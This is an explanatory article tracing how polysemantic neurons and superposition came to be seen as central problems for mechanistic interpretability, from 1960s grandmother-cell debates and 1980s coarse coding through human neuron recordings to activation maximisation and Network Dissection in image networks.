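# How polysemanticity and superposition came to be seen as the central obstacle to interpreting neural networks

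## Neurons, features and directions

Many single units in artificial neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has units by having the properties overlap on shared units. Both ideas matter chiefly to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by working out what its internal parts compute.

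A neural network turns its input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, without anyone deciding in advance what each sum will measure.

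A neuron, or unit, is one entry in a layer's list, and its value for a particular input is its activation. The whole list for one input is the activation vector, which gives the coordinates of a point. If a layer has two neurons and a picture produces the activations 0.8 and 0.3, the picture is the point (0.8, 0.3) on a graph with the first neuron on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. A layer with 768 neurons needs 768 axes, too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers call the space with one axis per neuron the layer's activation space.

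Neural networks would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for left-facing curves and another only for dog snouts. A person could label the neurons one at a time, follow the weights between them, and read the network like a wiring diagram. They would still have to test each label before trusting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for the word "blue". Its activation is large wherever the word occurs and close to zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down pushes the network's output towards or away from blue things. The second condition rules out a neuron that is correlated with blue but has no effect on the rest of the network.

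Some neurons pass tests of this sort, but many do not, and Elhage and colleagues thought that those that pass are rare in large language models. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. "Unrelated" means unrelated as far as a human observer can tell, so calling a neuron polysemantic describes what it responds to without explaining why.

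### What a feature is, and where it lives

Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, but nobody has managed to define it exactly. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered that chemists have not yet described. They settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead place features in the network, defining them as geometric structures in activation space that predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on its expression. The disagreement matters because whether a network holds more features than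 neurons depends on what counts as a feature.

Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction, which specifies how much of each neuron to combine. A direction can also consist of a single neuron. When a feature is present with strength 0.8, the activation vector moves 0.8 of a step along that feature's direction. When several features are present, the steps add up. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products. This picture is a hypothesis about trained networks. Part of Elhage and colleagues' argument for it is that a neuron in the next layer computes exactly this kind of weighted sum, so it can pick out, in a single step, a feature that lies along a direction.

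A basis is a set of directions used to describe a layer's activations, much as a position in a city can be given by compass points or by the street grid. The neurons are one basis among many, and in some layers nothing favours them. For example, one can apply any reversible linear transformation to the vectors a language model uses to represent words, then build the reverse transformation into the weights that come next. The model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something different. This does not work in a layer that applies a ReLU to each coordinate separately, because cutting off negative values and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not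 guarantee that they will.

A feature is sparse if it is absent, with a value of zero, on most inputs. For example, most pictures contain no dog snout, and most sentences do not mention Lisbon.

### Two features, then three, in two dimensions

Suppose a network that processes photographs has a layer of two neurons, which represents two features, dog snouts and car wheels. Snouts lie along the first neuron, in direction (1, 0), and wheels along the second, in direction (0, 1). A photograph with a clear snout (strength 0.8) and a faint wheel (strength 0.3) produces the activations (0.8, 0.3). Each neuron represents one feature, so each can be labelled with that feature.

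If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, snouts lie along (0.71, 0.71), wheels lie along (−0.71, 0.71), and the same photograph lands at about (0.35, 0.78). A snout alone raises both neurons, while a wheel alone raises the second and lowers the first. Anyone who inspected only the second neuron would find it firing for both snouts and wheels, and might conclude that the network had confused them. But the two directions are still at right angles, and the dot products are still 0.8 and 0.3, up to rounding. Rotating the axes back by 45 degrees would make each neuron respond to a single feature again. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the two features occupy two dimensions and don't interfere with each other.

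Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to explain why they define superposition by feature directions rather than by the behaviour of neurons. Their definition, taken from earlier work, has two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoding procedure must still recover every feature to some stated accuracy. The rotated pair doesn't meet the first condition because the dot product of its directions is zero. Rotation remains one of the rival explanations for polysemanticity in real networks, but researchers dispute whether it accounts for much of it.

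Superposition only occurs once a third feature, such as leaves, is added to the same two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so the best arrangement spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart, with snouts along (1, 0), wheels along (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves along (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks, some of which learned triangles like this one without having them imposed.

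If this layer is shown a photograph with a snout at strength 1 and nothing else, the readout is 1 for snouts and −0.5 for both wheels and leaves. The two false signals are interference, which occurs because the feature directions overlap. Here a ReLU on the readouts removes the interference by setting the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. The same holds for any one feature that appears alone, at any positive strength.

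With a snout and a wheel both present at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the correct two features remain, each at half its true strength. Unequal strengths give a worse result. The photograph with a snout at 0.8 and a wheel at 0.3, which the two earlier arrangements recovered perfectly, now gives 0.65, −0.1 and −0.55, and the ReLU removes the wheel.

The simple decoder causes that error, because the point still determines the answer. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three directions for red, green and blue, and observe that a point in the plane determines the underlying colour as long as no more than two of the three are present. When all three are present, it no longer does. A dark red made of one third red lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two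 thirds blue. Three equal features cancel to (0, 0), the same point as a blank photograph, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in one photograph in a hundred, then only about one in a hundred of the photographs that contain any of them contains more than one. If each appears in half of all photographs, the share is 57 per cent. Shi and colleagues consider a smaller case, with two features and a single neuron. One feature pushes the neuron up by 1, the other pushes it down by 1, and each occurs independently with probability p. A network that keeps one feature and always reports the other as absent has an average squared error of p. A network that stores both and reads them back with ReLUs fails only when both occur, and then it misses both, so its error is 2p². Storing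 both gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and when p is one in a hundred the error is fifty times smaller. Guessing the dropped feature's average instead of zero would help the first network a little, but not when p is small. The ReLUs are essential because the best purely linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

A layer with more features than neurons must contain polysemantic neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons can also occur in layers without more features than neurons. Superposition is worthwhile only for sparse features.

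### Why large spaces have room for so many directions

Representing three features in two dimensions is a modest gain. Superposition matters more in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions that are all exactly perpendicular (orthogonal), because each new one uses up a dimension. A high-dimensional space can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular, since even two directions chosen at random are usually close to perpendicular. If each is a vector of length 1, its entries have a typical size of 1/√n, so the dot product is a sum of n terms of size around 1/n. Some terms are positive and some negative, so most of the sum cancels, typically leaving about 1/√n. For 768 dimensions that is 0.036, an angle of roughly 88 degrees. The textbook *Mathematics of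 Data Science* (2026) illustrates this with a sphere. If one vector points to the north pole, a second random vector will almost certainly point close to the equator, because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies there.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, so the space can hold a great many such directions. Kainen and Kůrková showed in 1993 that, for a fixed allowed deviation from perpendicular, the number grows exponentially with the dimension, as *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) recounts. That result describes long-run growth, but real networks have particular widths. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) used simulations at those widths to see how far apart a computer could push a set of directions. The figures below give the largest overlap between any two directions in the best set found, where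 0 means exactly perpendicular and 1 means identical.

| Number of directions | 32 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The smaller versions of the language models BERT and GPT-2 use vectors of 768 numbers. Luisto fitted 8,000 directions into a space of that size, about ten times the number that can be exactly perpendicular, with no pair closer than about 85 degrees. With 8,000 directions in 32 dimensions, the closest pairs are within 60 degrees of each other. These are the best sets his methods found, and better ones may exist. He also tested the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which writers on superposition, including Elhage and colleagues, often cite here. Applied directly to 768 dimensions, with overlaps of up to one third allowed, the lemma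 guarantees only about 13 directions, far fewer than the 768 perpendicular ones that exist. It becomes useful only in much larger spaces, so for networks of ordinary width the simulations are better evidence that many nearly perpendicular directions can fit.

Only a limited number of features can be active at once without interfering with one another. An overlap of 0.036 is harmless when one other feature is active, but with a hundred random features active at full strength, the leaks add up, even after partial cancellation, to a typical false signal of about 0.36. A decoder can reduce this interference by subtracting a small threshold from each readout before the ReLU, so that weak positive leaks are removed along with the negative ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse such a decoder for features that are simply on or off. For directions spread as evenly as possible, they prove that it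 always identifies the active features correctly if their number is at most of the order of the square root of the number of neurons. If the active features are chosen at random, it can handle far more, but it occasionally fails. In both cases, the number of features active at once must stay well below the number of neurons, although the total number of features can be well above it.

A polysemantic neuron in a real network could therefore come from either the second or the third arrangement in the worked example. The right rotation would make everything legible in the second, but no rotation would in the third. There, reading the network requires finding more directions than it has neurons, without knowing beforehand how many there are or what they stand for. The history of the subject is largely about how researchers came to believe they were facing the third arrangement, and whether they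 had good reason to.

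## One cell per concept or many cells: neuroscience and connectionism from the 1960s

Neuroscientists argued about whether a single cell can stand for a single thing long before anyone could inspect a trained network. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the serious version of the idea to Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist who published it in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells in the cat visual cortex respond to more specific patterns at each successive stage of processing. Konorski reasoned that if the sequence continued, its last stage would contain cells that respond to a whole face, a hand or a place. He called them gnostic units, after the Greek word for knowledge. He also had evidence from brain damage. Some patients with brain injuries lose the ability to recognise faces while the rest of their sight remains good, and monkeys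 with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain, become bad at telling objects apart by sight.

The name "grandmother cell" came from a joke that Jerry Lettvin, who had studied vision in frogs, told his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1969. A fictional neurosurgeon discovers some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", and removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. These are monosemantic neurons with a lot of redundancy, since in the joke each concept has thousands of cells and losing one or two would do no harm.

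In 1972, the vision physiologist Horace Barlow took a position between two earlier views. William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness was attached, and Charles Sherrington had answered in 1940 with a "million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow thought that one cell could not capture everything in a percept, but that a small number of "cardinal" cells could do so together. He also suggested that sensory systems describe a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible, an idea that later vision researchers developed into sparse coding.

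Meanwhile, Gross and his colleagues at MIT had found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. Konorski had predicted much the same and took the finding as confirmation. On closer study, however, even the most selective face cells usually fired for several faces, more strongly for some than for others, and different cells were sensitive to different aspects of a face. Gross concluded that a particular grandmother probably corresponds to a pattern of firing across a specialised group of cells. He suggested that monkeys seemed to have face cells but no banana cells because they must tell individual faces apart, though faces are very alike, but have little need to tell one banana from another.

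The debate was hard to settle partly because the term "grandmother cell" had no fixed definition. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that writers used it sometimes for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother and sometimes for a cell that responds to any grandmother, and left open whether the cell would respond to her voice as well as her face. In 1979 Hubel and Wiesel wrote that they doubted such cells existed but had "no good alternative to offer".

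### Coarse coding

Connectionists, who model thought with networks of simple neuron-like units, worked out an alternative in the 1980s. Hinton (1981), in *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems*, asked how such a network could represent whole shapes, which is harder than representing the small image fragments handled in early vision. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the fullest statement in a book chapter, *Distributed Representations*. They call a representation local if it uses one unit for each thing. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. They grant that local units are easier to name and understand, but warn that the understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions.

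Their main example is the position of a dot in a square. If some units record its horizontal position and others its vertical position, the network can represent one dot. With two dots, it has no record of which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. A local code avoids it by dividing the square into small cells and assigning a unit to each, but this takes many units. A hundred units make a 10-by-10 grid, so a dot moving across it passes through ten distinguishable positions, and doubling that number takes 400 units. If a feature has k continuous properties, accuracy grows as the kth root of the number of units. An edge in three-dimensional space has six such properties, so doubling the accuracy takes 64 times as many units.

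Coarse coding uses large, overlapping zones instead. If 100 circles are scattered at random over the square, and each unit switches on when the dot is inside its circle, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. A dot moving in a straight line enters and leaves every circle whose centre lies within one radius of its path, so the units can distinguish about twice as many positions along the path as there are such circles. If the square has sides of length 1 and the circles have radius 0.1, about 20 of the 100 centres are close enough, which gives about 40 positions. Circles of radius 0.2 give about 80. In general, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units, r the radius of the zones and k the number of properties. For the edge with six properties, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 32.

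Vaguer units give a more precise code, even though each active unit narrows the dot's position only slightly, because very little of the square lies inside all the active circles and outside all the inactive ones. Hinton and colleagues explain the gain by the information each unit carries. An on-off unit carries the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time. A unit in the 10-by-10 grid is on for one dot position in a hundred and carries 0.08 bits. A circle of radius 0.2 covers about an eighth of the square, so its unit carries 0.55 bits.

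This argument also shows when coarse coding will fail. The figures below come from applying the same arithmetic to several randomly placed dots at once, ignoring effects at the edges of the square.

| 100 units arranged as | Positions along one side | Units on, 1 dot | Units on, 5 dots | Units on, 20 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 grid | 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Circles of radius 0.1 | 40 | 3% | 15% | 47% |
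| Circles of radius 0.2 | 80 | 13% | 49% | 93% |

With 20 dots, nearly all the wide circles contain at least one, so the activity looks much the same wherever the dots are, while the grid still shows which cells are occupied. Hinton and colleagues warned that coarse coding works only if the features are relatively sparse. They suggested as a rule of thumb that a zone be about as wide as the distance between features present at the same time. For circles 0.4 across, that allows about six dots. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe coarse coding as gaining accuracy by giving up resolution. Accuracy means how far a point must move before its code changes, and resolution means how close two points can be before the code no longer distinguishes them.

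Another limitation of coarse coding is that neighbouring points activate nearly the same units and so have nearly the same effects on later units. This is useful when neighbours ought to have similar effects. If a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by overlapping patterns, then learning that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas do. The same overlap is harmful when the items are unrelated, an effect Hinton and colleagues already called interference.

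### More words than units

Words are a hard case for distributed codes, because similar spellings often have different meanings. The obvious solution is to give each word its own unit. Hinton and colleagues analysed a network that instead puts a layer of "word-set" units between spelling and meaning. Each word-set unit responds to a set of words, for example all those that begin in a certain way, and sends a signal to every element of meaning, or "sememe", that occurs in any of those words. A sememe unit switches on only if it receives a signal from every active word-set unit.

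All the correct sememes come on, because the word itself belongs to every active set. A wrong sememe comes on only if each of those sets contains another word with that sememe. If a proportion p of all words have the sememe, each set contains w words, and each word activates u units, the probability of this error is (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ.

If the network has 100 word-set units (u = 100) and 200 words (w = 200), and each sememe occurs in 1 per cent of words, the probability that a given wrong sememe comes on is about 5 in 10 million. With 400 words, it rises to 16 per cent. Only about one sememe in a hundred is correct for any given word, so the wrong ones would then outnumber the right ones by about 16 to 1. If each sememe instead occurs in 10 per cent of words, the code is useless even with 200 words, because almost every wrong sememe comes on.

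Elhage and colleagues described superposition in similar terms 36 years later. In both accounts, the network represents more items than it has units, errors stay negligible as long as features are rare, and a threshold removes the partial signals from overlap. The threshold of a sememe unit, set just below the number of active word-set units, has the same effect as a negative bias followed by a ReLU.

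Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this type. It learned 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings, using 20 word-set units, and was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one of the word-set units usually made several words slightly less reliable instead of deleting one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word. Hinton and colleagues compared these errors to a form of acquired dyslexia in which a patient reads "peach" as "apricot". The experiment shows that a distributed code can survive damage, but it didn't test the calculation above, because the network had as many word-set units as words.

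Unlike later researchers, Hinton and colleagues did not measure sparsity and had no way of finding the code from the activity alone. They chose the proportion p and put it into a formula, without measuring how rare features are in real data or training networks on data of varying sparsity to see when the representation changes. The designers of these networks had assigned the meanings of the input and output units themselves, so they never had to learn from the activations a set of directions larger than the number of units.

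### Two meanings of "distributed" and an older "superposition"

Connectionists and neuroscientists used "distributed" in more than one sense, and Elhage and colleagues separate two of them with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. The example has sixteen objects, four shapes in four colours, and neurons that are either on or off. A local code has one neuron for the red triangle, another for the red square, and so on. One way to make the code more distributed is to have four neurons for shape and four for colour, so that independent properties have independent neurons. Another is to number the objects in binary over four neurons. Elhage and colleagues call the property of the eight-neuron code decomposability, and identify superposition with the binary code having more objects than neurons.

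The codes behave differently when two objects appear at once.

| Code for the sixteen objects | Neurons | A red triangle and a blue square together |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per object | 16 | Both objects are readable |
| Four for shape, four for colour | 8 | Red, blue, triangle and square are readable, but not which goes with which |
| Binary number | 4 | The pattern is that of some single object |

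Each of the binary code's sixteen patterns already stands for one object, so any combination of two objects looks like a single object. The code works if the network sees only one object at a time. The middle row is the binding problem again, which Elhage and colleagues set aside by treating the scene as just a co-occurrence of red, blue, triangle and square.

Whether the binary code contains superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each of the sixteen objects is a feature, there are four times as many features as neurons. But suppose the first two neurons encode shape and the other two encode colour. Then each neuron represents one binary property, such as being red or blue rather than green or yellow, and the four neurons represent four features without overlap. Most people would not recognise "red or blue" as a natural property, but as with the definitions of a feature in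 the previous section, it is hard to say exactly why it shouldn't count.

Connectionists also used the word "superposition", in a broader sense. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent structured information, such as who did what to whom, by adding patterns together on the same units. To record that Alice is the agent in a sentence, the network multiplies each number in the pattern for Alice by each number in the pattern for the agent role, which gives a table of products. It does the same for Bob and the patient role, then adds the two tables entry by entry. Each unit holds one entry of the sum. Multiplying the summed table by the pattern for the agent role shows who the agent is. If the two role patterns are perpendicular vectors of length 1, Bob's contribution becomes zero and the result is exactly Alice's pattern.

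So in Smolensky's usage, superposing representations means adding them together on shared units, whether or not anything is lost. The scheme can also be overloaded. With three roles spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, like the snouts, wheels and leaves of the previous section, retrieving the agent gives Alice's pattern minus half of each of the other two. Smolensky considered it an advantage that his scheme degrades gradually as the structures grow.

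In 1991 the philosopher Tim van Gelder went further, arguing in a survey of what connectionists meant by "distributed" that superposition was the core of the idea. On his account, a representation is superposed if the same resources represent several items at once, so that no part of them belongs to one item alone. This applies to a network's weights as well as its activations, since every connection may help to store many memories. It also applies to cases like the rotated snouts and wheels of the previous section, which share both neurons. Elhage and colleagues exclude such cases. In their terms, a code can be "maximally distributed", with every neuron helping to represent every input, and still contain no superposition.

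Elhage and colleagues thought their work differed from the neuroscience they had read by giving a central place to co-occurrence, meaning how often features appear together. They observe that a motor system that reaches for one target at a time can tolerate extreme superposition, whereas visual neurons that must cope with white noise, which contains every spatial frequency at once, can tolerate very little. Their distinction from earlier work is fair to much of the literature on neural codes but less fair to the connectionists, because the 1986 rule about the spacing of simultaneously present features is a rough rule about co-occurrence.

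### Recordings from human brains

Evidence on single human neurons comes mostly from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes before operating to find where the seizures start, and researchers can record from individual cells while the patients look at pictures or listen to stories. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that a neuron in one patient's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. It fired for all seven different pictures of her that they showed the patient and for none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry and to her written name, so it cannot have been detecting a feature of a particular image.

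Quian Quiroga and his colleagues did not claim that the Aniston neuron was a grandmother cell. They could show each patient only a limited number of pictures, so they could not rule out that a neuron responded to other things. The next day, the Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. They estimated that each concept activates up to a million of the roughly one billion neurons in that part of the brain, and probably fewer, based on how often about a hundred pictures activated any of the neurons they recorded. At the upper limit, each concept activates one neuron in a thousand, so if a person knows 10,000 concepts, each neuron responds to ten of them on average. Such a code is very sparse, but its neurons are not each dedicated to one concept. When the researchers did find a second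 preferred stimulus, it was usually closely related to the first, and neurons of that kind are not polysemantic in the sense of responding to unrelated things.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that such recordings favoured localist theories, in which familiar words, objects and people have units of their own. He thought critics had misunderstood how localist models behave. In a network with one unit per word, the unit for a word also becomes partly active when the network reads a similar word, so weak responses to other stimuli don't refute the theory. David Plaut and James McClelland, who had co-written the 1986 chapter, replied in 2010 that Bowers had taken too narrow a view of distributed codes. Connectionist networks can learn codes that are dense, sparse or anything in between, so they too can have highly selective units. More damagingly, they asked what a localist unit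 stands for. If a neuron fires for Aniston and Kudrow, a localist can say that it stands for Aniston and responds to Kudrow because the two are similar, or that it stands for the blonde actresses in *Friends*. The recordings fit both descriptions, and it isn't clear that any recording could rule one out. Researchers who label units in artificial networks face the same problem.

Neurons may also respond to several things because this makes distinctions easier to read out, which has little to do with saving space. The 1986 chapter includes a toy language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. If units respond only to individual letters, no choice of weights lets a single output unit accept the two words and reject the other two, because each letter that distinguishes them occurs once in a word and once in a non-word. Adding units that respond to the letter pairs "wi"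 and "le" solves the problem. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made a related argument about real neurons in 2013, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and were then tested on them in one of two ways. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of picture, order and type of test in a way that adding up separate effects could not reproduce, a property called nonlinear mixed selectivity. It spreads the population's activity over more dimensions, which allows a simple readout to draw more distinctions. The number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This kind of mixed selectivity expands a few variables into many dimensions, whereas superposition squeezes many features into few. Mixed selectivity has since become one of the rival explanations for polysemantic units in artificial networks.

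The most direct connection between the two fields is a recent preprint, described by Yan and Hayden (2026) in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, that borrows the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" from research on artificial networks. Their team recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 epilepsy patients who listened to 47 minutes (7,346 words) of stories from a radio programme. For each neuron, they fitted a regression that predicts its firing from the meaning of the current noun, represented by 100 numbers taken from the language model GPT-2. They then used the regression to predict the neuron's response to 50,000 nouns.

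The neurons had broad preferences with several separate peaks. To look for shared structure, Yan and Hayden grouped the responses into 13 modules and compared the words that most strongly drove each module with randomly chosen words. The words were closer in meaning than chance would predict in only one module, no different from chance in eight, and further apart than random words in four. Individual neurons also tended to prefer words more scattered in meaning than random sets. Simulated concept cells, modelled on the earlier findings, each responded to far fewer words, and their population activity hardly reflected similarities of meaning.

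The neurons' preferences also depended on context, differing more between stories than within one in all 15 patients. The best model of the firing allowed the preceding words to change how a neuron responded to the current word, and about a quarter of the neurons showed reliable responses only in that model. This is another example of mixed selectivity, here for words and their contexts.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Aniston recordings. Yan and Hayden suggest that showing isolated pictures of famous people favours dedicated neurons, whereas ordinary speech, which presents thousands of concepts in quick succession, favours a different code. The earlier experiments also concentrated on neurons that are usually silent but respond strongly to a particular picture, so some of the difference may come from which cells each group chose to study.

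The evidence that the neurons are polysemantic is reasonably good, although most of it depends on the fitted model, since the patients did not hear the 50,000 nouns. Yan and Hayden repeated the analysis with a method that favours sparse answers, in case the regression had made the neurons look more broadly tuned than they are, and the results held. They also sorted the electrical signals by hand, with a second person checking, which matters because two neurons mistaken for one would look polysemantic.

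Yan and Hayden's evidence for superposition is weaker than their evidence for polysemanticity. They say their findings support the idea that the brain uses superposition to represent more stimuli than it has coding dimensions, and that language suits superposition because it has many concepts that rarely occur together. But their regression gives each neuron a direction in a space of word meanings, and the words furthest along an arbitrary direction can easily be unrelated. A population with no more features than dimensions could therefore look the same if its features didn't line up with single neurons. The excess scatter in the preferred words is harder to explain that way. Yan and Hayden speculate that spreading a neuron's preferences widely covers more of the space of meanings with less redundancy. Testing for superposition would require comparing the number of features with the number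 of dimensions, and an average of 33 neurons per patient provides very little data for that.

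## What single units in image networks seemed to mean, 2009 to 2018

Neuroscientists record from a cell while showing the subject pictures, and note which ones make the cell fire. The same experiment is much easier with an artificial network, because a researcher can read every unit's activation exactly, try a million pictures, and compute the picture that would excite a unit most. For about a decade, this was the main way to work out what the units in image networks meant.

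First-layer units need no such treatment. Each one computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its weights can be displayed as a picture, which often looks like a pen stroke or an edge. A unit in a later layer has weights on other units, and displaying those shows nothing recognisable. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, considered two ways round this. One is to search a dataset for the inputs that give the unit its highest activations. That leaves a person to decide how many inputs to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each picture matters. The other, which they named activation maximisation, is to construct the input by solving

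x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the input x, ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector of pixel values, and ρ is the average length for images in the dataset. Fixing the length stops the search from raising the activation simply by increasing the contrast. The search starts with random pixels, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, rescales the image to length ρ, and repeats until the activation stops rising. For a first-layer unit, the resulting image is proportional to the unit's weights, so the method agrees with the older one where both apply.

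This kind of search can stop at a local maximum, so Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starting images for each unit. Their networks had three hidden layers and were trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some patterns resembled parts of digits, others gratings or corners, and the best pattern for one unit usually activated the others only weakly. Each unit therefore seemed to have a single preferred pattern, as one would hope if units stand for single things. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because their images were simple.

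Larger networks soon produced units that were easy to name. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues reported a unit that responded to cat faces, in a network with about a billion weights trained on some ten million unlabeled images from YouTube. In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues showed people the image patches that most excited each unit in a network trained to classify scenes, and asked for a short description. Many units were object detectors, including one for table lamps, although the training labels named only the type of scene.

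### Random directions look meaningful too

Reading units one at a time assumes that the neurons are a special basis. Erhan was also among the researchers who first tested that assumption, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They showed a trained network pictures it had not learned from and, as others had done, picked the ones that activated each unit most. They then chose a random direction, meaning a random weight for every unit in the layer, and picked the pictures whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with it.

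Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions, first in networks trained on handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, an influential image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. One AlexNet unit picked out white flowers, and another picked out round objects that were green or yellow. One random direction picked out white dogs, and another picked out dogs with brown heads. They saw no difference in kind between the units and the random directions. They concluded that meaning in the higher layers lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units, and they doubted that networks use separate units to represent the different causes of variation in their data.

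Szegedy and colleagues displayed a few rows of pictures for each condition and judged by eye that every row had a theme, but they did not measure how strong the themes were or count how often they appeared. There are also good reasons to expect a theme for almost any direction.

A classifier's later layers give similar pictures similar activation vectors so that the output can treat them alike. The pictures furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near one another and to look alike. A random direction can also look meaningful because it weights some neurons more heavily than others. In a layer of 256 units, the weights of a random direction of length 1 are typically about 0.06 in size, but the largest is usually around 0.18. Pictures that strongly excite a few of the most heavily weighted units can be among those furthest along the direction. So even if every neuron stood for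 exactly one thing, some random directions would look meaningful.

Top pictures are also poor evidence about single neurons, because they show only a neuron's strongest responses. Suppose a unit's activation averages about 10 for cats and 6 for cars, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a set of 50,000 pictures includes 500 of each. The ninth-highest cat will score about 12, six standard deviations above the average car. Anyone who inspects the top nine pictures will see nine cats and call the unit a cat detector. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that such analysis does not explain a unit's behaviour on the rest of its inputs.

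### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Settling the matter required a measure that used every picture and didn't depend on someone's impression. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced one for convolutional networks. Each unit, also called a filter or channel, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its activations form a map of where in the picture it responds. Bau and colleagues treated each map as a possible outline of a concept.

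Bau and colleagues combined several existing datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. People had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset, and kept the regions above that level. They then scored how well these regions matched the outlines of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both across the whole dataset divided by the number in either. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04.

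A threshold of 0.04 is generous. If a unit's regions and the concept's outlines cover equal areas, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8 per cent of each lies inside the other. The best detectors for buses and aeroplanes in more recent networks score above 0.25, which means an overlap of more than 40 per cent under the same condition. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also had people check the labels. In AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for units that people had been able to interpret, against 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

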